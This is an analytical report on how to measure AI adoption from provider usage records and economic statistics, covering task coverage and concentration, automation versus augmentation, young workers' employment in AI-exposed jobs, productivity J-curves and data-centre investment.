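OpenAI labels individual messages instead of whole conversations. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes a monthly sample of 1 million messages from adults with Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts. If a clerk makes one request and asks twelve follow-up questions, that single job has thirteen chances of entering the sample. Some messages, such as "now do the same for March", also mean little without the earlier ones. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*,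 OpenAI therefore gave its classifier up to nine earlier messages as context in a study of more than 800,000 work messages from American users.

For *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft recorded both what the user was trying to do and what the AI did in 200,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. Someone with a jammed printer, for example, is trying to repair a machine, but the chatbot only gives instructions. In 40% of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's had nothing in common. The data are old now, but usage records can still mislead in this way, because a chatbot that could only explain things might appear in them under plumbing, cooking and law.

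### Coverage and concentration

By Anthropic's broadest measure, coverage, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs by February 2026. A task can count even if only a tiny fraction of the people who do it have tried Claude, so Claude was not necessarily doing a quarter of the work in those jobs.

The coverage figure is also cumulative, so it can rise but not fall. A task that makes up one in a million conversations has about a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but more than a 99% chance of appearing in at least one of five such samples. Coverage could therefore grow just because Anthropic kept sampling. However, it barely changed between November 2025 and February 2026, and almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier sample.

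Concentration, the share of use that goes to the most common tasks, can move either way:

| Records | Period | Share of use in the ten most common tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, work messages from personal accounts | Early 2025 to July–September 2026 | 56.0% → 51.1% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 to February 2026 | 24% → 19% |
| Claude API | August 2025 to February 2026 | 28% → 33% |

The levels in the ChatGPT row are not comparable with those in the Claude rows because OpenAI sorts messages into 165 broad activities, while Anthropic uses O*NET's much narrower tasks. The ten largest of 165 categories will hold a larger share than the ten largest of several thousand.

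The two Claude rows moved in opposite directions partly because programmers switched from the app to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic appears in the API sample. Between August and February, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. A switch between products can therefore make consumer use look more diverse and business use less diverse, even when people are doing the same work.

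Some programmers may also have moved from ChatGPT to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the year to early 2026, the O*NET category that covers programming fell from 11.7% to 6.7% of American work requests to ChatGPT, while requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0%. Nobody can tell from these shares alone how many programmers stopped using AI for code and how many switched to Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the records probably underrepresent business and technical use.

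### Automation and augmentation

Automation means handing a task to AI, and augmentation means working on it with AI. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user gives a plain instruction, such as "translate this document", or only reports back on what needs changing. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something, or wants to learn.

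Automation is much more common in the API, where a program often sends the request and no person waits for the answer. Billing support is a typical use. Automated sales outreach and financial trading each at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February. But the overall share of automation in the API fell sharply over the same months, and augmentation rose slightly on Claude.ai.

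The amount of automated work can grow a lot even as its share of usage falls. If API traffic tripled while automation fell from 80% of it to 60%, the number of automated requests would be 2.25 times as high. The share is also a poor guide to generality. Having Claude translate one sentence counts as automation, while spending a week designing an unfamiliar machine with Claude's help counts as augmentation.

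Anthropic's June 2026 report also rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat app and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks (Anthropic, 2026). About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

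Better models explain only part of this difference. Claude Code users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models, far more often, but Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the cheaper Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The comparison doesn't rule out that people who choose a coding agent are also more willing to delegate.

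OpenAI's business records also show a move towards delegation. Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial de agentes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Codex produced 64% of the tokens that Codex and ChatGPT wrote for business customers. Between February and the August report, weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, but only fivefold among engineers. OpenAI did not publish the user counts, so the vast majority of Codex users could still be engineers. For example, if Codex had started with 100 lawyers and 100,000 engineers, it would have gained 10,700 lawyers and 400,000 engineers.

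### The effective number of tasks

A top-ten share ignores how use divides within the top ten and everywhere outside it. A better measure of breadth takes every task into account:

effective number of tasks = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Each *s* is one task's share of total use. If 20 tasks each have 5%, the answer is 20. If one task accounts for nearly all use, the answer is close to 1, no matter how many others appear occasionally. Economists use the same calculation to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

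Suppose coding accounts for 50% of an AI system's use and fifty other tasks for 1% each. The squared shares add up to 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255, so the effective number of tasks is 1/0.255, or 3.9. Total use then doubles, coding's share rises to 60%, and each other task's share falls to 0.8%. The squared shares now add up to 0.3632, and the effective number falls to 2.8.

| | Share before | Share after | Units of use before | Units of use after | Growth in use |
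|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 60% | 50 | 120 | 140% |
| Each of fifty other tasks | 1% | 0.8% | 1 | 1.6 | 60% |
| All tasks | 100% | 100% | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Use became narrower by this measure, even though people used the system 60% more for every task other than coding. Without coding, the effective number is 50 both before and after. Providers could avoid this confusion by publishing the measure with and without the largest task, along with how much use of each task grew.

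The top-ten shares that Anthropic published are not enough to show whether the effective number of tasks rose on Claude.ai. A top-ten share of 24% could mean anywhere from about 17 effective tasks, if one task has almost all of that 24%, to about 174, if the ten are equal and the rest of use is spread across very many tasks. For a share of 19%, the range is about 28 to 277. The fall in the top-ten share makes a rise in the effective number likely, but the ranges overlap widely. Researchers could calculate the effective number for ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers the share of each work activity for download.

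Their answer would still depend on the list of tasks. If OpenAI split every task into four equally common ones, the effective number of tasks would quadruple even if nobody changed how they used the model. The answer would also depend on whether they count requests or tokens. If a firm sends 100 coding requests of 10,000 tokens each, and 100 requests of 500 tokens for each of nine other tasks, it has 10 effective tasks counted by requests and 2.1 counted by tokens. Both figures are correct, but if a provider switched from one to the other, usage would seem to have changed dramatically. Requests from coding agents are also hard to count. Claude Code, for example, splits a job into many small calls, which Anthropic may label as different tasks.

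### Why use can widen without a more general system

Lower prices are the simplest alternative explanation. Few people would pay a dollar for a summary of a supplier's email, but many would pay a tenth of a cent. If the price falls that far, many email summaries will appear in the records, even though the model could already write them when the price was higher.

New products can have the same effect. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. The product may well have added new abilities, but adding a specialised image generator to a chatbot does not make the rest of the system better at unfamiliar work.

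A change in customers can broaden total use even if no individual uses AI for anything new. If a provider's existing customers only write code and an equal number of newcomers only write letters, the effective number of tasks rises from 1 to 2. Anthropic thinks an influx of casual users in February contributed to the greater variety on Claude.ai. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The remaining conversations, which were for work, stayed at about 46%.

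The same newcomers also lowered the average wage attached to tasks on Claude.ai, from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. Anthropic attributes the fall mostly to an increase in simple questions about topics such as sport and the weather, and to coding moving off Claude.ai. People in a wider range of jobs may also have started using Claude, but such a small fall is weak evidence of that.

Longer-standing customers also use Claude for a wider range of tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of use among people who had signed up at least six months earlier, and 22.2% among newer users. Both groups had access to the same models that week, so improvement in the models cannot explain the difference. Experienced users were also about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, after controlling for task, model, type of use and country. Learning may explain both results, but people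 who find few uses for Claude are also more likely to leave, and Anthropic cannot observe those who have left.

Wide use can also come from a collection of separately engineered tools. Among the 10% of OpenAI's business customers that generate the most text per user, 21% of weekly users used plug-ins in June and 19% used reusable skills. At firms in the middle of the range, the figures were 9% and 3%. These features connect agents to a company's own tools and instructions. If a law department needs one set and a sales department needs another, the records show a single product spreading to both, but not how much work each department did to prepare it.

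### Workers who ask for help outside their own jobs

OpenAI has also studied the breadth of individual workers' use. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, July 2026) found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks associated with an occupation other than the user's own. The more widely quoted figure, 43.5%, excludes generic work, meaning activities that too many jobs share to be informative. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* gives writing, summarising and scheduling as examples.

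Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) reports that generic work made up 61.5% of the messages. The two headline figures therefore describe the same requests, since 43.5% of the remaining 38.5% is about 17% of all messages. In Exame's figures, designers borrowed the most from other occupations. Other occupations' tasks made up 35.2% of designers' messages, while design tasks made up only 1.7% of other groups' messages.

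This crossover could make jobs broader, but it can happen without the AI doing a wide range of tasks. Calculating financial data and solving problems in computer systems were among the three most popular outside tasks in all seven of the other occupational groups. A system that was good at only those two tasks could produce a lot of crossover. The study also has no comparison with the time before AI, when a designer might have looked up a spreadsheet formula on a website or asked a colleague in finance.

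### When narrow use hides broad ability

Heavy use for coding also doesn't show that a system can do little else. An earlier *Anthropic Economic Index report* argues that firms typically adopt important technologies for a narrow set of tasks before finding more general uses. Programmers can try an AI agent without much permission and test its output quickly, while the wholesaler's accountants may need several approvals before they can start.

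Claude's users think it can do more than the usage records show. Anthropic surveyed them from April 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to usage data. Respondents consistently put the share of their own tasks that AI could do unaided above the share that Anthropic had seen people in their occupations bring to Claude. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since regular users are probably more impressed by AI than most people, and their jobs may include only some of the tasks that O*NET lists for their occupation.

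Respondents with at least 15 years of experience estimated the share of their work that AI could do at about 10 percentage points lower than first-year workers did. The more experienced workers may know about parts of the job that AI handles badly, such as judging when an unusual case needs different treatment. Newer workers may also spend more time on tasks that are easier to hand over. Both groups' estimates are untested, but the survey gives reason to doubt that actual use marks the limit of what AI can do.

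### Errors and omissions in the records

Each provider's records cover only its own customers. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's linked survey worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% of respondents were women. Respondents may differ from other Claude users, but computing accounts for a similar share of Claude's total use. If a programmer switches from ChatGPT to Claude, ChatGPT's recorded use becomes broader and Claude's narrower, even if the programmer uses AI for the same work.

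Classification errors can make use look broader than it is. A classifier that mislabels 1% of a million conversations produces 10,000 false labels, enough to put a few conversations under each of thousands of tasks that nobody brought to the AI. Vague categories can make use look narrower than it is. Making decisions and solving problems was the most common American work activity in OpenAI's data in early 2026, with 21.6% of requests. That category could cover choosing a supplier, diagnosing a broken pump or planning a merger, so a system might become much more versatile without any change in the figure.

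The same classifier can give different trends when the sampling changes. An earlier analysis by OpenAI and Harvard researchers found that requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use in the year after July 2024, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's current series uses the same classification prompts but shows a rise from 16.7% to only 18.3% by June 2025. The earlier analysis took one message from each conversation, which gives long conversations less weight, though this may not fully explain the difference. The two estimates of the one-year rise differ by more than eight points, which is larger than the five-point fall in ChatGPT's top-ten share, though that fall comes from a different classification.

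O*NET also describes work that people have already done, so it lacks suitable categories for new kinds of work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff there spend time on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing. A classifier has to file such work under the nearest existing task or leave it out. As agents send more requests to other agents, it may also become harder to tell which human task a request belongs to.

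Providers rarely know what happened to the output, which is the most serious gap in usage records for anyone interested in integration. Exame points out that Chin and Richmond count messages instead of hours of work, and do not show whether anyone used the answers or had an expert check them. Claude's rating of whether a conversation succeeded has the same weakness. It might record a success when a clerk thanks it for a list of late payments, even if she later finds that two of them had already been paid.

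Much of what agents produce may go unread. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Repeated use is a somewhat better sign that output is worth having, and OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) finds that some tasks outside people's occupations become a regular part of their AI use. But people can also keep using something that saves time even if it does the job badly.

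### Following the same customers

A provider could learn much more by following a fixed group of customers across the release of a new model, so that newcomers don't change the results. Ideally the provider would first give the new model to a randomly chosen half of the group, at the same price and in the same product. Letting customers choose when to upgrade would work less well, because those who upgrade early are probably the most eager to find new uses.

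Suppose customers in both halves regularly use AI for six kinds of task at the start. Three months later, those with the old model use it for seven and those with the new model for nine. Of the three kinds of task added by customers with the new model, practice and other changes would account for one and the new model for two. The provider would also need to check how well the new tasks went, since an announcement might lead customers to try more things with disappointing results.

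This experiment would show that the new model widened use, but not whether it had become better at tasks nobody had prepared it for. To test that, the provider could list every kind of task for which it had made training examples, tools or special instructions, and give the list to an outside auditor before the release. If successful use then rose almost as much on the unlisted tasks as on the listed ones, the improvement would look general. Making a complete list would be hard, because models learn from so much text that even their developers may not know everything it covers.

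OpenAI tried a simpler comparison in *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, which examines business use around the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. From 20 April to 22 November, weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold, so reasoning models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. For each of 19 types of department, OpenAI then compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval tasks with how quickly that department's share of requests to these models grew.

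The correlation was 0.34, so differences in test improvement accounted for only about 12% of the variation in growth. With 19 departments, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about 15% of the time if there were no link. OpenAI cautions that benchmarks do not capture everything that influences use. It does not say whether it followed the same customers throughout, and it does not separate tasks that received special preparation from the rest. GDPval is also OpenAI's own test, so scores could have improved most in the departments whose work it had trained its models hardest to do.

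Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools, which rules out more productive recruits as the whole explanation for the increase. But the employees chose when to adopt the tools, the tools and models were improving together, and producing more work doesn't necessarily mean doing a wider range of it.

Firms that use AI could record what happens to its output after it is produced, which providers cannot see. For example, a wholesaler's accounting software could record whether a clerk posted an AI-written entry unchanged, corrected it or deleted it, and whether anyone reversed it before the books closed. If several software suppliers agreed on the same few measures, researchers could compare accounts departments with warehouses and clinics before and after a model release. They would not have to guess from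 chat transcripts whether the work was good, but they would need customers' permission and would have to protect business secrets carefully.

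## Would jobs and growth figures show mass deployment?

If AI replaced human labour across the economy, official figures would almost certainly show it. They could easily fail to show a smaller change, in which most industries use AI routinely but still employ about as many people. So far the broad American figures look much as they did before generative AI, apart from heavy investment in computing. The main exception is that employment has fallen since late 2022 among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

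### What should move if AI replaced labour

Models of explosive growth assume that machines could eventually do all the work, so that twice as many of them would produce twice as much. The economy would then grow at a rate of roughly:

growth = *s* × *A* − *d*

Here *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *A* is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. If *s* is 25%, *A* is $0.50 and *d* is 7%, growth is 5.5% a year. If better AI then doubles *A*, growth rises to 18%.

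Capital's share of income, the part that goes to owners of machines, software and buildings instead of workers, would also rise towards 100%. Output per hour of human work would rise sharply. Businesses would put more of their investment into chips, servers and software. Interest rates would probably rise, even after adjusting for inflation, partly because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save.

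Employment in exposed occupations is harder to predict, because cheaper work attracts more customers. If prices fall in line with labour costs, then:

employment after / employment before = *k*^(*ε* − 1)

*k* is how many times more productive each worker becomes, and *ε* (the elasticity of demand) measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If AI doubles productivity and *ε* is 0.5, employment falls by 29%. If *ε* is 1.5, it rises by 41%. Employment in an occupation could therefore grow even if its workers used AI all day, so steady employment is evidence against mass replacement of workers but not against mass use of AI.

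### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 12 American indicators of this kind in its Transformation Tracker. By "transformation" it means a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), seven of the 12 showed no evidence of transformation as of May 2026, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The July update, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), has one more in the mild group:

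| Rating, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy consumption; capital's share along the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest sector |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
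| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |

Three of the indicators come from a list of six that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021. The lab left out another from his list, the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear in theory whether the ratio should rise or fall. It might rise at first, as data centres are built before they produce much, and fall later, when they produce far more per dollar.

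The lab rates each indicator in three steps:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the indicator tends to stray from that line and for how long.
2. It simulates many versions of the years after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and only the usual fluctuations continued.
3. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one between the 80th and the 95th is mild. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

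The choice of 2010 in the second step matters a great deal. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points every year since 1997, and its ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of one point. The threshold for strong evidence is then about 1.6 points above the 2010 level. The share would have reached that threshold in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and would count as strong evidence today even though it has risen at the same pace throughout.

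Capital's share of income seems to be a case like this. In its own note on the indicator, the lab describes a historical upward trend that continues "without signs of abatement", and its note on the other strong indicator is nearly the same. Economists have many explanations for the rise, including cheaper machinery, weaker unions, production moving abroad and less competition. If the wholesaler pays $700,000 in wages and makes $300,000 in profit, capital's share is 30%. If a competitor leaves the market and the wholesaler raises its prices enough to make $400,000, the share rises to 36% without any new technology.

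The lab chose this method because it wanted a lasting trend to count as evidence. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy has been moving towards automation for decades. It doesn't help much in judging what AI has done since 2022, for which a change in the trend would be better evidence. The supply-chain indicators may be a better guide to full automation. They measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, added up across every stage of production. This share would reach 100% if machines could build more machines without paid labour. For electronics, it is flat or falling slightly.

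Even if nothing had changed, about two or three of the 12 indicators would land in the mild or strong groups by chance, assuming they all moved independently. Six did in July, but several of them overlap, so this is less surprising than it looks.

The tracker's productivity reading could also stay neutral through a large wave of adoption. Under the task formula from Acemoglu's estimate, AI that helped with 48% of all tasks and cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27% would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If growth normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, it has to be about one point above normal to count as even mild evidence. The lab built its tracker to detect explosive growth, and firms could use AI for half their work without causing that.

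### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records give earlier and more detailed signals. ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers, shares anonymised records with the Stanford lab. The lab follows about 25,000 firms that stayed in the data for five years. In November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation. The lab sorts more than 730 occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

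| Yearly change in employment since November 2022 | Least exposed group | Most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |

These figures run to April 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended its data to June in an August update. Employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

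The gap has grown, but by less than the study's headline figures might suggest. Earlier versions reported 13% and then 16%, using a calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. The 19% comes from a simpler method, by which the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

The gap also involves few jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the lab's sample in late 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point difference in growth for these exposed young workers comes to about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would barely show in total employment.

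The gap comes from hiring, as firms have taken on fewer young people in exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them than other young workers. An accounts department could shrink without dismissing anyone by leaving a junior post empty each time a clerk moves on.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched occupations to Anthropic's records of automation and augmentation among Claude's users. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each one-standard-deviation increase in automation, and this link weakened steadily with age. Augmentation had no clear link to young people's employment and a small positive one for workers over 40. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. But these are correlations across occupations,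 and they share the weaknesses of Anthropic's usage records.

### Is AI the cause?

Occupations that are exposed to AI also differ from others in many other ways, especially education. At most 35% of workers have a degree in each of the least exposed occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap in growth between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 points to 9. In a larger sample of firms with a shorter history, the gap fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

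It isn't clear which estimate is better. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for some other reason, the smaller figure is better. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks, the comparison removes part of AI's own effect.

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation. The occupations that people can do from home are largely those that AI can help with, and managers may find it harder to train and supervise beginners they rarely meet. Suppose 90 of 100 occupations exposed to AI allow remote work, but only 10 of 100 unexposed ones do. Suppose also that remote work cuts juniors' share of new hires by 5 percentage points wherever it is possible, and that AI has no effect. The share then falls by an average of 4.5 points in exposed occupations and 0.5 in the others, so a researcher who ignored remote work would wrongly attribute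 a 4-point fall to AI.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analyzed AI exposure and remote work separately, a large difference in either one predicted that juniors' share of hires would be about 5 points lower by 2025. When they analyzed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

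The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that juniors' share of hires began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. So ChatGPT can't have started the decline, though AI could have prolonged it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried Lambert and Schindler's method on ADP's records and found that AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The difference may come from the data, since Brynjolfsson's team used payrolls and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap among occupations that people can rarely do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks. Lambert and Schindler showed that a comparison based on AI exposure alone is unreliable. They don't claim to have ruled out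 large effects of AI on work, and their study covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard avoids the problem of exposure by asking who actually used AI. An early version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours and compared adopters with non-adopters over time. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) rules out effects of more than 2% on either pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Employers did add tasks such as checking AI's output, and adopters tended to move into better-paid occupations, though too few did so to raise average earnings.

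Denmark also has an employment gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI, according to the Stanford lab's summary of the study. But changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were replacing junior workers, their employment should fall more at firms that encourage its use.

This is good evidence against large early effects on the firms and workers that adopted AI, but weaker evidence about effects that adopters and non-adopters share. If every employer puts off hiring because it expects AI to improve, comparing employers will not reveal the delay. The Danish results also stop before most firms had access to agents that could finish long tasks.

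Yale University's Budget Lab looked more broadly at whether Americans were moving between occupations unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes how the researchers compared changes in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch with changes in earlier periods. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before AI was common at work. The lab's 2026 research also found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment.

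That rules out a rapid upheaval across the whole labour market, but it does not contradict the payroll study. If the missing 0.9% of jobs had all reappeared in other occupations, the overall mix would have shifted by less than a percentage point. The Yale team's main source, the government's monthly Current Population Survey, is also too small to track specific groups of young workers. If a month's sample contained 40 young programmers, chance alone would change the count by more than six people nearly a third of the time.

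The payroll study has the opposite weakness, because ADP's client firms are not typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations grew to 13 points in ADP's data, but to only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey of households. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health care and public administration. Some young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may have found similar jobs at firms outside the sample.

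Firms have probably become less willing to hire young people for certain office jobs. AI may be one of several reasons, but how much it contributes is unknown. None of these studies supports the claim that AI has already reduced employment across the economy.

### Why productivity may fall before it rises

Productivity figures can also mislead, because they understate growth early in a technology's adoption and overstate it later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) called this pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major technology has to train people, clean up its records and redesign jobs. This work has lasting value, but national accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary cost, so measured productivity falls. Later the work raises output, and measured productivity rises by more than it should because statisticians did not count the work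 as an investment.

Suppose two of the wholesaler's ten accounts staff spend a year preparing for an AI system, and one of them continues for a second year. The table shows invoices handled per member of staff if the project works and if it fails, assuming there is always enough business to keep everyone busy.

| Year | Staff preparing for AI | Project succeeds | Project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
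| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,800 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 15,000 | 10,000 |

In year 1, productivity is 20% lower in both cases, so someone looking only at invoices and staff numbers couldn't tell a promising investment from a waste of time. The ambiguity lasts longer for a whole economy, because firms start in different years and some are still preparing when others begin to succeed.

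The J-curve has some support. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper by Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, cites a study of American manufacturers in which AI first reduced output per worker and later raised it. But the official survey behind that study covered years before generative AI had spread, and results for factory equipment may not apply to office software.

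The J-curve can explain weak figures only for a limited time, because uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising, however high its level. To hide a true gain of 0.5 percentage points a year, firms would have to increase their uncounted spending by 0.5% of national output every year. After four years they would be spending an extra 2% of output, or more than $600 billion a year in the United States. That is conceivable, but it should show up in training hours, consultants' bills and the time managers spend on AI projects. If those stopped growing and measured productivity still didn't rise, the better explanation would be that AI had failed to produce the expected gains.

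Official figures so far provide little evidence for or against mass deployment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note from July, compares productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries such as finance and information, but the differences between the groups have been fairly steady over time. A widening gap would be an early sign that AI was raising productivity. AI may speed up individual tasks without widening the gap, just as faster coding has led to few extra software releases.

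Statisticians may also miss real gains in services, where they often infer output from revenue. Suppose an accountant uses AI to prepare the same number of tax returns in half the time, and halves her price. Her productivity has doubled, but statisticians will see this only if the official price index captures the price cut. Otherwise, they will record that her output fell by half along with her hours, and that her productivity didn't change.

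### Data centres count before anybody uses them

Growth figures can also make AI look more widely used than it is. Building a data centre adds to GDP months or years before any customer uses it, so a construction boom would raise growth even if nobody ever used the data centres.

Much of the equipment comes from abroad, which reduces the effect on GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by only $4 billion. Soto and colleagues find that software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of that contribution in quarters when they jumped.

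Nobody can give an exact figure, because the national accounts have no line for AI. Computer investment includes ordinary office machines, and power investment includes lines and plants that serve factories. Technology companies' spending totals also include spending unrelated to AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking gear made up about a third of the property and equipment on Amazon's books, and much of the rest was warehouses and other logistics.

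Growth figures could also be misleading when the boom ends. If investment in data centres rises from $300 billion to $400 billion, the increase adds to GDP growth. If it stays at $400 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth, even if firms are using more AI than ever. A slowdown in GDP growth at that point would be weak evidence that adoption had slowed.

The boom also affects the Transformation Tracker. Two of its four mild ratings in July were for information-processing equipment and electricity generation, which data centres can raise before AI changes how any firm works. Soto and colleagues conclude that the economy is in a "buildout phase", not at the start of broad job displacement. Signs that it had moved past this phase would be investment accompanied by higher productivity, or a lasting change in employment among exposed groups, they suggest.

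### Late and revised figures

The surveys that ask firms the most detailed questions are also the slowest. Goldschlag compares the main American ones:

| Survey | What it asks about AI | Delay before results |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Use by firms, every two weeks | Less than a month |
| Current Population Survey | Nothing; researchers add exposure scores | Short; the survey is monthly |
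| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Nothing; researchers add exposure scores | Until the following spring |
| Annual Business Survey | Detailed questions, but only in some years | About two years |
| Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Spending on AI, planned for the 2025 edition | Only 2023 results were out by mid-2026 |

The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, but few answer each round, so it withholds about 28% of the survey's state-level figures to protect confidentiality. Someone who wants to know how quickly AI is spreading among wholesalers in one state might have to wait for a slower survey.

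Revisions to survey data can be as large as the effects researchers are looking for. When the Census Bureau improved its immigration estimates, it changed the weights it uses to scale up the 2024 American Community Survey to the whole population. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young exposed workers was 2.2 points with the new weights and 4.7 points in a simple count of respondents. The simple count isn't necessarily better, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the choice of weights, which has nothing to do with AI.

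Surveys about AI's effects will also become less reliable as AI spreads. Goldschlag lists seven difficulties in measuring those effects, one of which is that firms find them harder to isolate the longer they use AI. A wholesaler that has recently adopted AI software can probably tell whether it has eliminated any jobs. After five years in which the company has also changed its warehouse, its suppliers and half its staff, its finance director could only guess. Executives' reports that AI has had no effect on employment are therefore more useful now than similar reports will be once AI is routine.

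Workers are no better able to tell, because an applicant who doesn't get an interview can't know whether the firm gave the work to AI or had a bad year. Researchers could separate the two causes if they could link employers' records to the date each firm began using AI. ADP's data don't currently allow this because the firms in them are anonymous.

The delays alone could leave a forecast unresolved for years. If most industries began to rely on AI in 2027, the fortnightly survey might show wider use within weeks, but it would not show how much work AI was doing. The Annual Business Survey could provide more detail in about 2029, if it included questions on AI that year.
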